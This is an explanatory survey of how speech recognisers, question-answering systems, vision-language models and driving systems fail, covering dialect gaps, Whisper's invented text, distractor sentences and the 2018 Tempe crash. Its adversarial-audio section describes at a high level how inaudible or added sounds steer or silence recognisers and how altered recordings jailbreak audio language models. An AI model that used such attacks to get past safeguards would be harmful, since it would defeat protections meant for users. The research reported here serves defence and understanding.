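S, D and I are the numbers of words the recogniser substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words the person said. If someone says "turn left at the next junction" and the system writes "turn left at next function now", it has deleted "the", substituted "function" for "junction" and inserted "now", making three errors in six words, or 50%. Inserted words add errors without increasing N, so the rate can exceed 100%.

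Word error rate treats every word as equally important. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, note that "metrics" and "the mets" both have a 50% error rate as transcripts of "the metrics", though only the first keeps the meaning. Results also depend on how researchers clean up the text before comparing it. On speakers with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, Whisper beat Amazon's recogniser when Mei's team left in most of the hesitations and repetitions, but Amazon's did better when the team removed them. Small differences between systems in separate tests are therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

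### The gap between Black and white speakers

The 2020 study tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It used 2,141 snippets from each group, averaging 17 seconds and matched on length and on the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best, with 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, with 45% and 23%. The average error rate exceeded 50% on 23% of the Black speakers' snippets, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

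Error rates were higher where the Black speakers used more features of African American Vernacular English. In Princeville, North Carolina, where the sampled speech had the most features of the dialect, the median error rate was 38%. In Rochester, New York, where it had the fewest, the median was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento.

Either half of a recogniser could have caused this. The language model might expect a different grammar, or the part that handles sound might match Black speakers' pronunciation poorly. The companies' language models were not public, so the researchers used three that were, including OpenAI's GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of next words that a model considers reasonable at each point:

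perplexity = exp( − average of log P(word | earlier words) )

GPT-2 gave standard grammar a lower perplexity, with 67 for "he's a pastor" compared with 305 for "he a pastor". Over all the snippets, however, its perplexity was lower for Black speakers, at 45 compared with 55, perhaps partly because they used fewer different words. Their speech should therefore have been slightly easier for the language model to predict.

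The researchers then compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in exactly the same words, such as "and then a lot of the":

| Recogniser | Word error rate, Black speakers | Word error rate, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

Different wording cannot explain this gap, so Koenecke and colleagues attributed it to pronunciation and rhythm, and ultimately to a shortage of training audio from Black speakers. This explanation is likely, although outsiders could not inspect the training data. The test does not fully rule out the language models as a cause, because phrases that both groups use will contain little of the grammar that differs between them.

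Any differences in recording quality seem to explain little of the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers. The Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette tapes in 2004, and human transcribers marked something as unintelligible in 16% of the snippets from the Black speakers' interviews, compared with 11% from the white speakers'. But leaving out the doubtful snippets hardly changed the results, and the median error rate was still 31% in Washington, DC, where the interviews were recorded digitally in 2016.

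### Sentences nobody spoke

Whisper generally transcribes speech accurately, but it sometimes adds sentences that nobody said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 13,140 clips of people retelling fairy tales, describing pictures and talking about their lives. About two-fifths of the clips came from people with aphasia. The study ran the clips through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023, and looked for transcripts that had extra words and differed between runs. Invented text tended to change from run to run, so this method found it efficiently, but it missed any that came out the same both times.

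A manual check confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added a recipe that involved softened butter in the first run and egg wash in the second. Another speaker trailed off after "Cinderella danced with the prince and", and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" The researchers classed 38% of these cases as harmful because the invented text contained violence, false facts about people or false claims to authority. In one of these, the speaker described a boy who had taken an umbrella, and Whisper added that the boy killed several people.

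"Thank you for watching" sounds like a caption from an online video, which suggests that Whisper's training data included such captions. The researchers cite reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos. These reports are weak support because they describe what Whisper transcribed, not what it was trained on.

They also suspected that pauses trigger the inventions. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia, who paused much more, and in 1.2% of clips from people without it. Within the aphasia group, however, clips with inventions were 42.4% voiceless on average, only slightly more than the 40.6% for the rest. Mei's group found stronger evidence. In transcripts from October 2023, each additional 10 percentage points of voiceless audio was associated with about 24% higher odds of an invention, after adjusting for aphasia, background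 noise and other factors.

*Careless Whisper* retested the 187 clips in December 2023, and only 12 of Whisper's transcripts still contained invented text. In earlier runs on the same clips, 312 of 374 transcripts had contained it, so luck cannot explain the improvement, which probably came from an update to Whisper the month before. Five rival services added no invented text to these clips, though the comparison was unfair to Whisper because the clips were chosen for its failures. But Mei and colleagues tested six services on a broader set and also found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts, in at least 0.9% of clips. Of the 56 confirmed cases, 53 involved speakers with aphasia.

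Word error rate does not reflect how much these invented passages matter. A reader who sees "orchestra violence" can guess that the speaker said "violins". But when Whisper added to one speaker's account of an illness that he had taken "hyperactivated antibiotics", nothing in the transcript showed that he had not said this. Mei's group cites press reports that a medical transcription tool built on Whisper had processed more than 7 million doctor visits.

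### What later models do with silence

Invented text is easy to count in recordings without speech, because the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3, a later version, produced text for 40.3% of such recordings, often subtitle phrases, applause markers or animal noises. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.88% for the same version on different recordings, so the rate depends heavily on which sounds the testers choose.

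Aparin's team also found that a simple classifier could detect signs of a coming invention in the numbers inside Whisper's first network. Adjusting those numbers cut the rate of inventions to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. Papernot and McDaniel had used their check to find similar signs inside image classifiers. General-purpose language models that read only the text are much worse at detecting inventions. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), GPT-4o mini caught 62.6% of them, but about 70% of the passages it flagged were not inventions.

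Rival systems now appear to produce text from noise too. Many newer recognisers are built around a language model, and *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several of these on recordings of noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the recordings, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system. The paper used its own set of recordings, which may have favoured its system.

Speech recognizers now rarely invent text when transcribing actual speech. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) found invented text in Qwen3-ASR's output for 0.014% of English samples and 0.345% of samples that mixed languages. The worst model tested reached 1.778% on mixed languages. These rates are not comparable with Whisper's 1.4% because the recordings and the definition of invented text differ. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) gives the same figures for Qwen3-ASR, but it left out one collection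 of recordings whose short, unreliably labelled clips raised every model's rate.

Whisper is still widely used, and other speech recognisers learn from its transcripts. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that this training can pass on Whisper's defects. The defects don't always carry over, though. *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper, a smaller model trained on Whisper's output, hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

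### Noise, distance and accent in 2026

Current speech recognisers make few errors when the speaker is close to the microphone. In *FFASR* (2026), a benchmark that simulates room acoustics, they averaged a word error rate of 4.4% on nearby speech, and the best and worst systems differed by less than two percentage points. For distant speakers, the average rose to 10.1% with little noise, 20.5% with moderate noise and 41.3% with heavy noise. In heavy noise, the gap between the best and worst systems grew to about 30 points, and the most compressed models generally did worst. Some systems filled noisy stretches with invented sentences, which pushed their error rates above 100%.

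*Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), which tested British accents in voice assistants for banking and finance, shows the same pattern. The average error rate rose from 6.0% on clean recordings to 12.9% at telephone quality and 28.6% when several problems occurred together. A version of Qwen3-ASR that processed audio in chunks had an unusually high error rate on Scottish speakers, but the offline version was the most robust system in the test. The way engineers feed audio to a network can therefore matter as much as what the network has learned.

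Accent gaps have persisted too. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) used new recordings that models could not have trained on, and still found substantial gaps between standard English and six accents, including Indian, Scottish and Singaporean. In *PAREDA* (2026), by contrast, the Phi-4 model's error rates for five accents were between 8.6% and 9.2%. White noise or faster speech made every model it tested less accurate. With white noise, the error rates of OpenAI's Whisper service ranged from 14.7% to 22.5%, depending on the accent.

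None of these tests repeats the 2020 comparison of Black and white Americans. A 2025 review, *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, says studies consistently find higher error rates for speakers of the dialect. In the October 2023 transcripts that Mei's group analysed, the error rate was 4.9 points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers, after adjusting for pauses, noise and education. The 16-point gap found in 2020 came from different recordings and wasn't adjusted for these factors, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the gap has narrowed.

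### Assistants that wake by mistake

A voice assistant usually waits for a wake word such as "Alexa". A small network on the device continuously scores how closely about the last second of sound resembles the wake word, and switches the assistant on if the score passes a threshold. In 2020, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy reported more than 1,000 sound sequences that set off assistants by accident. For example, "election" could wake Alexa and "a city" could wake Siri.

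Even a very accurate detector will sometimes activate by mistake. If it checks the sound ten times a second, it makes 864,000 checks a day, so a false alarm rate of one in a million produces almost one false activation a day. Engineers can raise the threshold, but the device will then miss more genuine requests, probably most often from people whose accents it already recognizes poorly.

One false match can also lead to others. In 2018, an Amazon Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a family's private conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. Amazon said the device had mistaken a word for "Alexa", then taken later parts of the conversation for a request to send a message, the contact's name and a confirmation. Each error made the next one possible because the device was now processing what it heard as commands.

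### Adversarial audio

Carlini and Wagner showed that they could make DeepSpeech transcribe a recording as almost any sentence they chose by adding sound that people would barely notice. They took 100 recordings, picked ten wrong sentences for each, and succeeded every time. The added sound averaged 31 decibels below the original, so its peak was about 3% as high. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, or speech as silence.

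Carlini and Wagner's attack had severe practical limits. It required full access to the network, and its recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker. Slight random noise spoiled the basic versions, and making them withstand noise required an added sound about three times as large. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) describes a later method, CommanderSong, that worked through the air, though its inventors had confirmed this only with music clips.

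Goodfellow's explanation for altered pictures, that the effects of many tiny changes add up linearly, works less well for sound. Carlini and Wagner could cause random errors with a single calculated step, but they had to adjust the recording thousands of times to make the network output a chosen sentence. They thought that converting the sound into slices and then passing it through many layers made the network's response too irregular for one step to work.

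Other attacks exploit the microphone. DolphinAttack, from 2017, carried spoken commands on ultrasound, which people cannot hear but the microphone's electronics turned back into ordinary speech. It worked on several phone assistants and on an Audi's navigation system, from less than two metres away. The recogniser made no error in these cases, because the microphone had passed it a command.

Later work has extended such attacks to newer models. In *Muting Whisper* (2024), researchers at Cambridge found a 0.64-second sound that made Whisper transcribe nothing for more than 97% of speech samples when it was placed before them. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) attacked openly available audio language models, which take in sound and answer in text. Altered versions of harmless recordings made these models give responses that their developers had trained them not to give. As with the stickers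 on stop signs, the fact that attackers can fool a model whose weights they can study doesn't establish that they could fool a closed assistant through a moving car's microphone.

### Weak matches and poor sound

The dialect gap fits well with the similarity account, in which errors come from weak matches. The words were the same, but the pronunciation was probably less common in the training audio, and errors increased with the number of dialect features. Gaps in the training data explain these errors equally well, and the remedy under either explanation is to record more speakers of the dialect.

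Distance and noise are different because they destroy information. At the noise levels where recognisers got 41.3% of words wrong, people might have struggled too. Whether these errors count as brittle failures therefore depends on how well people do on the same recordings.

Poor sound explains missing and garbled words, but not the recipes or the man's antibiotics. A person who hears only a hum would write nothing. Whisper can also output no text, so it isn't forced to choose a wrong answer, unlike a classifier without a "something else" category. When the audio contains little usable information, Whisper's output depends mostly on the patterns of text it learned in training, much as the caption about the refrigerator did.

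## Mistakes in question answering

A system that answers typed questions receives the exact words, so its errors can't come from mishearing. This makes them better evidence than speech recognition errors of how these systems handle language. Errors in question answering also matter for driving systems such as DriveLM, which rely on a vision-language model's answers.

### Picking an answer or writing one

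Many systems of the 2010s, including the one that answered "Jeff Dean", could only pick a span from a passage that contained the answer. Some designs estimated the start and end of the span separately:

P(answer runs from word i to word j) = P(start at i) × P(end at j)

Such a system can often succeed through the shortcut of finding a phrase of the right type near words from the question.

A generative system writes its own answer instead and may have no passage to work from. Its shortcut is to answer a question as if it were a similar, familiar one, even when one changed word makes the familiar answer wrong. Many current products combine the two methods. A search engine finds passages that match the question, and a language model writes an answer from them, so errors can occur at either step.

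### One irrelevant sentence

Jia and Liang tested the first kind of system on SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Their Super Bowl example used a paragraph about Peyton Manning, who played in a Super Bowl at 39. The previous age record belonged to John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The system answered correctly until Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." This sentence is about a different competition and gives a jersey number instead of an age, but it contains a quarterback's name, a number close to 38 and a name similar to Super Bowl XXXIII.

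A program drafted these sentences by replacing important words in the question with opposites or closely related words, supplying a made-up answer of the right type, and turning the result into a statement. For example, it turned a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Hired workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer.

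The usual score on SQuAD is F1, which gives partial credit:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the system's words that belong to the right answer, and R is the share of the right answer's words that the system gave. If the system answers "quarterback John Elway" instead of "John Elway", P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 80%. The averages were:

| Passage | Sixteen systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 92.6 |
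| With one added sentence, chosen at random | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| With the most damaging of up to five sentences | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The last row is unfair to people, who got up to five chances to make an ordinary slip. The added sentences rarely fooled them. Of the mistakes people made only after a sentence was added, 27.3% were answers taken from that sentence, compared with 96.6% for the four systems studied most closely. The systems also gave some odd answers because they estimated the start and end of an answer separately. If a system placed the end of its answer in the added sentence but the start elsewhere, it returned everything in between.

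The systems held up better when the question repeated a phrase from the original passage word for word. For one system, the question shared a four-word phrase with the passage in 41.5% of the attacks it survived and 21.0% of those it failed. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) examined 100 of these attacks on a newer system, which scored 84.6 on the ordinary test. An added sentence could fool the system by changing an important word from the question that the system gave little weight. For example, a system that barely uses the word "Super" in a question about the Super Bowl may take its answer from a sentence about the "Champ Bowl".

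Training on such sentences seemed to solve the problem at first, raising one system's score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. Jia and Liang then put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and used different fake answers, and the score fell to 39.2. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers it had seen in training, such as "Jeff Dean".

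The reading systems treated two sentences as equivalent although a changed word had given them different meanings. In one sense, this is the opposite of the error with Szegedy's school bus, where the image classifier changed its answer although the meaning of the picture had not changed.

### Sentences made of the same words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for the same shortcut in systems that decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge," but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, even though it contains all the same words.

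The standard training collection, MNLI, gave systems little reason to notice this. It contained 2,158 pairs in which the second sentence used only words from the first and the implication held, against 261 in which it did not. Answering "yes" whenever the words overlap is therefore right 89% of the time. McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS around three versions of this cue:

| Cue for answering "yes" | A pair on which the cue fails |
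|---|---|
| The first sentence contains all the words of the second | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." |
| The second is an unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." |
| The second is a complete clause within the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." |

The cue gives the right answer for half of the 30,000 pairs in HANS and the wrong answer for the other half. The team tested four systems, including BERT, a language model from Google that was then among the best. All four were nearly always right when the cue was right, but most of their scores were below 10% when it was wrong. Guessing would have scored 50%, so scores near zero are good evidence that the systems were following the cue. BERT scored about 84% on the ordinary MNLI test but 0% on HANS pairs that only swapped the subject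 and object.

Workers recruited online also found HANS hard, getting 76% right, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the online workers did about equally well whichever answer was correct, so word overlap probably didn't cause their mistakes.

Separate tests had found BERT good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects, but training on MNLI had not made it use that ability on HANS. When McCoy's team added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS. They also tried withholding some types of sentence from the added examples. When they kept only the passive examples whose answer was "no", BERT got every passive example whose answer was "yes" wrong, presumably because it had learned a new shortcut of answering "no" to any passive sentence.

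### Asking Google's Talk to Books

Talk to Books, which Google released in 2018, was meant to do more than match words. It had converted the sentences of 100,000 books into feature vectors that were supposed to capture meaning. It converted a user's question the same way and returned the twenty sentences whose vectors were most similar to the question's.

In the chapter *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* of *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis describe asking Google's Talk to Books who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver. Six of the twenty answers named Judas, and nine concerned Micah, a much more obscure figure in the Book of Judges. When they changed "pieces of silver" to "coins", two of the twenty answers named Judas. When they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", none did.

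Marcus and Davis's other questions provide weaker evidence against Talk to Books. It could not name the oldest Supreme Court justice in 1980 or list the seven Horcruxes in the Harry Potter books, probably because no indexed sentence gave the whole answer. A tool that retrieves single sentences can't be expected to combine several. The Judas questions are a fairer test, since vectors that capture meaning should change little when "coins" replaces "pieces of silver". However, Marcus and Davis chose the questions themselves, and a few striking failures aren't enough to estimate how often the system makes mistakes.

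The chapter also claims that no AI of the time could reliably answer simple questions about a children's story in which a boy finds a wallet. On one day in November 2018, a leading system got two of four such questions right. Language models now handle questions like these routinely, so tests for the old weakness have to be less obvious.

### Five small kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) tested language models on school arithmetic problems with added clauses that sound relevant but don't change the answer. In its best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

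Every model they tested became less accurate. Phi-3-mini dropped the most, by over 65%, and even o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, declined significantly. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause generally didn't help, though a few models that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a lot. The models also tended to multiply whenever a problem mentioned a discount. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

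Schoolchildren make a similar mistake. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble asked young pupils how old a ship's captain was if the ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and most of them combined the numbers into an age. Pupils learn that every number in a school problem matters, and a model trained on school problems may learn the same thing. This makes the error easier to understand, but it is still an error in settings where irrelevant facts are common.

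### What the critics tested

The Apple paper made a second claim, that models do worse when only the names and numbers in a problem change. The team had turned 100 published problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, objected that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems. They reran the test on 20 openly available models and fitted the results to

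log odds of a right answer = difficulty of the template + effect of changing the names and numbers

Allowing for each template's difficulty left a statistically significant change in only eight of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which the Apple team had tried to avoid. Długosz and colleagues measured a problem's numerical load by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers written in digits:

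γ = Σ log₁₀ n

For the kiwi problem, γ is about 3.4, from 44 and 58. If both numbers were ten times as large, it would be 5.4. Accounting for this load explained half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect also disappeared under all four alternative prompts the team tried, two of which asked for a short computer program. The original claim about all language models was too broad, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that a model is unaffected, since a test with 100 templates can miss a modest drop.

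This criticism doesn't apply to the kiwi example, because Długosz's team left irrelevant clauses out of its study. Nobody outside Apple can exactly repeat the test with those clauses, since the company never released the problems.

### How an irrelevant number enters the calculation

Qu and Gomes (2026) built a replacement in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. A language model suggested three distracting clauses for each template, and a person picked one. For comparison, Qu and Gomes wrote harmless versions of the clauses with the same numbers. They then examined Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers.

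On ordinary problems, the model seemed to work in stages. By about layer 22 it had dropped surface details such as names, and by layer 36 it had selected the operations to perform. It filled in the numbers around layer 40 and produced the answer in the layers after that.

To find where the distraction took hold, the researchers ran the model on a harmless version it solved and a distracting version it got wrong. At one layer, they copied its internal numbers for the problem text from the first run into the second, and let it finish. They scored the result as

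ρ = (ℓ* − ℓ₀) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)

where ℓ₀ is the log probability of the final answer in the distracted run, ℓ₁ is that in the harmless run and ℓ* is that after copying. A value of 1 is a complete rescue and 0 is none. Copying worked fully up to layer 22, but ρ had fallen to 0.10 by layer 36. The mistake therefore became fixed while the model was choosing operations, before it filled in the numbers.

Qu and Gomes traced much of the effect to particular attention heads, which are units that each perform the soft lookup of attention. They identified 134 heads that pushed against using the distracting clause, and doubled their output:

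| Heads with doubled output | Share of distracted failures that became correct |
|---|---|
| Heads that pushed against the distracting clause | 51% |
| Heads that pushed towards it | 33% |
| Randomly chosen heads elsewhere | 19% |

The second row is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which some heads cause the error and others counteract it. On that account, strengthening the heads thought to cause the error should have made things worse. Qu and Gomes note that doubling a head changes everything it does during the answer, including useful planning. There is stronger evidence that these heads matter for planning. Switching off both groups cut accuracy to 2% on ordinary problems that the model normally solved, compared with 98% when the same number of random heads were switched off.

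One of these stages could still be similarity matching, as one step is in Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition. Here, "smaller than average" may resemble phrases that usually indicate subtraction. The Apple team's observation about discounts fits this reading, so the two accounts are closer than they appear.

This study appeared in September 2026, but its three models date from 2024. It helps explain why an older model fails, but does not give a failure rate for the strongest current models. Asking those models about Oliver's kiwis would not show how often they fail either, because the problem and its solution have been in print for two years and may have been in their training data.

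### Alexa's challenge and Google's glue

In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked an Amazon Echo for a challenge. Alexa suggested plugging a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touching a penny to the exposed prongs, which could have caused a fire or a severe shock. Her mother was there and stopped it. Amazon said it had fixed the error.

Alexa had found the suggestion on the web, where a dangerous craze of that kind had been circulating. The text was a good match for the girl's request for a challenge, but the match was not based on whether a child should try it. Almost any adult would have seen the problem without a special rule about pennies and sockets.

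Google's AI Overviews, which put a generated answer above the ordinary search results, made similar mistakes soon after their American launch in May 2024. One answer recommended mixing glue into pizza sauce to make the cheese stick, apparently based on an old Reddit joke. Another, based on an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion, advised eating at least one small rock a day. Few serious pages discuss how many rocks to eat, so a joke can be the best match for the search. The language model then restated the joke in a factual tone, which removed the signs that it was a joke.

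Google said some of the circulating screenshots were fake, and that it had restricted the use of satire and forum posts. It also said fewer than one in seven million distinct searches produced an overview that broke its content policies. An answer can be wrong without breaking those policies, so this figure is not an error rate.

Independent tests have found much higher error rates, though on harder material. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the sources. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with failure rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. A search engine can usually find the source of an excerpt by matching its exact words, so looser matching may have contributed to the errors.

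The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger test in October 2025, in which journalists from 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major inaccuracy in 20%. The 45% includes poor sourcing, so the 20% is closer to what most people mean by an error. Neither figure applies to search in general, because news organisations compete with the products tested for readers, and recent events are harder than settled facts. The test used the free versions available in mid-2025, which newer models have since replaced.

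### Answering without looking at the picture

In visual question answering, a system answers a question about a picture, but it can often guess the answer from the question alone. Yash Goyal and colleagues showed this in 2017 for the most popular dataset of the time. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" would have been right 87% of the time, because people seldom ask about things that aren't there. Goyal's team responded by pairing similar pictures for which the same question had different answers.

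Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, checked this more directly by replacing each picture with a blank white canvas and dropping any question that one of their four open models still answered correctly. They also dropped yes-or-no and either-or questions. Together, the two filters removed about a third of the original 10,700 questions.

The remaining questions helped separate failures of recognition from failures of knowledge. Shown a picture of the Mukden Palace in Shenyang, one model said the building was in Beijing. A follow-up question showed that the model had mistaken it for the Forbidden City, which is far more famous and was probably more common in the training data. In another case, the model recognised a pale tussock moth but still gave the wrong continent. Some errors like this went away when the question named the thing in the picture,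 so in those cases the model knew the fact but had not recalled it from the image alone.

The distinction matters in practice because a clearer picture won't supply a missing fact. Vo's team used the model's internal numbers to predict the type of failure before the model answered, then chose a remedy to match, which raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. Some of the failures involved pictures that the team had deliberately blurred or otherwise degraded, so the gain on ordinary pictures may be smaller.

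Models can also do badly on things that stand out at a glance. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh et al., 2025) showed models groups of similar objects with one odd one out and asked how it differed. GPT-4o's F1 score was 89.2 on simple computer-drawn grids and 47.6 on photographs. It scored 47.3 on photographs when told where the odd object was, so finding the object was not the main difficulty. It had to name every relevant difference from a list of seven, which included "focus", "location" and "pattern", and people might not always agree on those labels. The paper's title therefore somewhat overstates its evidence, and GPT-4o is no longer a current model.

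In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) generated images that contradict ordinary expectations, such as a black banana, a cat towering over city buildings and a burning ice cube, and wrote 4,698 questions with five options each. Five people checked the set and removed questions that gave away their own answers, such as one asking for the colour of "the green tiger". The best commercial model got about 60% right, compared with 96.04% for people and 20% for guessing.

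Some of the questions ask whether an object is contrary to common sense, which tests judgment as well as sight. Lin and colleagues also propose a stricter measure, based on the worst of a model's answers to six kinds of question about a picture:

S = min(p₁, p₂, …, p₆)

Here each p records whether one answer was right. If a model got each of the six kinds of question right 92% of the time, with unrelated errors, it would get all six right for only about 61% of pictures. Scores on this measure will therefore look much lower than ordinary accuracy.

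Lin and colleagues warn that a driving model might rely on the usual link between a colour and an action, and so misjudge a traffic light that is oddly lit or partly hidden. They did not test this, and questions about burning ice cubes are a poor substitute for such a test. A more useful test would show a model ordinary junctions where the signals are dark, or where a police officer is waving cars through a red light, and compare its answers with those for the same junctions on a normal day.

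## How a perception error becomes a crash

A wrong label in a car is an intermediate result, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer is the failure itself. Most driving systems pass information through several stages between the sensors and the brakes. A later stage may absorb the error, so the car still behaves acceptably, or amplify it by making further mistakes that depend on it.

### From sensors to brakes

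Cameras record colour, writing and brake lights in fine detail, but the system has to work out distances from the image. Radar works in fog but gives a coarse picture. Lidar works in the dark, but heavy rain, fog or dust can weaken its laser signal. Tesla's cars now rely on cameras alone, while other autonomous vehicles add lidar, as Newsday reported in March 2026.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Effect of a wrong label |
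|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, radio waves, laser reflections | Images, distances, speeds | No label yet, but later stages cannot recover what every sensor missed |
| Detection | Sensor data | Positions and sizes of objects | Absorbed if the car avoids any solid object, whatever its name |
| Classification | A detected object | A label such as "pedestrian" | The error starts here |
| Tracking | Detections from successive moments | One object with a history and a speed | Amplified if a new label starts a new history |
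| Prediction | Histories, labels, a map | Likely future paths | Amplified if the label determines the expected behaviour |
| Planning | Predicted paths, the route | A speed and a steering path | Absorbed by wide safety margins, amplified by narrow ones |
| Braking and steering | The plan | Forces on the wheels | Cannot correct the label, but hard braking can limit the harm |

Mislabelling an overturned bus may do no harm if the car still brakes for it. Mistaking a pedestrian for a post is more dangerous, because the system will predict that the pedestrian will stay still. The system can also label an object correctly but mispredict its motion, as with the towed pickup in Phoenix.

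Tracking supplies the speed that prediction needs. If an object is at position x₁ at time t₁ and x₂ at time t₂, then

speed = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

and the simplest prediction of its position τ seconds later is x₂ + speed × τ. Both formulas need at least two positions for the same object. If the system treats the second sighting as a new object, it has one position and no speed, unless a sensor such as radar measures the speed directly.

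### Learning to drive end to end

An end-to-end system replaces most of the chain with a network that learns to map sensor data directly to driving:

(steering, acceleration) = f(camera images, current speed, route)

Engineers train f on recordings of human drivers, adjusting its weights until its outputs are close to what the drivers did. Tesla has described its "Full Self-Driving" software (FSD) as end-to-end since version 12, which reached customers in 2024. FSD in customers' cars is still a driver-assistance system, and Tesla now adds "(Supervised)" to the name.

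A network that maps camera images directly to steering and braking doesn't have to name an overturned truck to slow down for it. It can also use details that a list of labels would discard, such as which way a pedestrian is looking. But it still responds to features learned from images, and the pale roof of a truck could produce features much like those of an open road. The error would then affect the steering and braking without appearing as a wrong label.

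When a car learns by imitating human drivers, one mistake can put it somewhere those drivers never went, where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to make another. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that if an imitator errs with probability ε at each of T steps, its total error can grow in proportion to εT² instead of εT. Engineers reduce this problem by adding training examples of recovery from mistakes. Some also bring back parts of the older chain by training the network to report objects and lanes along the way, or by keeping a separate emergency brake.

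An end-to-end system is also harder to investigate after a crash. We can learn from the best-documented fatal failure of a driving system largely because the system's software recorded a label and a predicted path at every step.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane road away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, with an employee behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, with no reported faults.

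| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the lane to the left | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
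| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and delays braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg in time, when it was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The system never labelled her a pedestrian, but changing the label did more harm than any single wrong label. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane, in 2.5 seconds. Her recorded positions would have shown this steady sideways movement if the software had kept them together.

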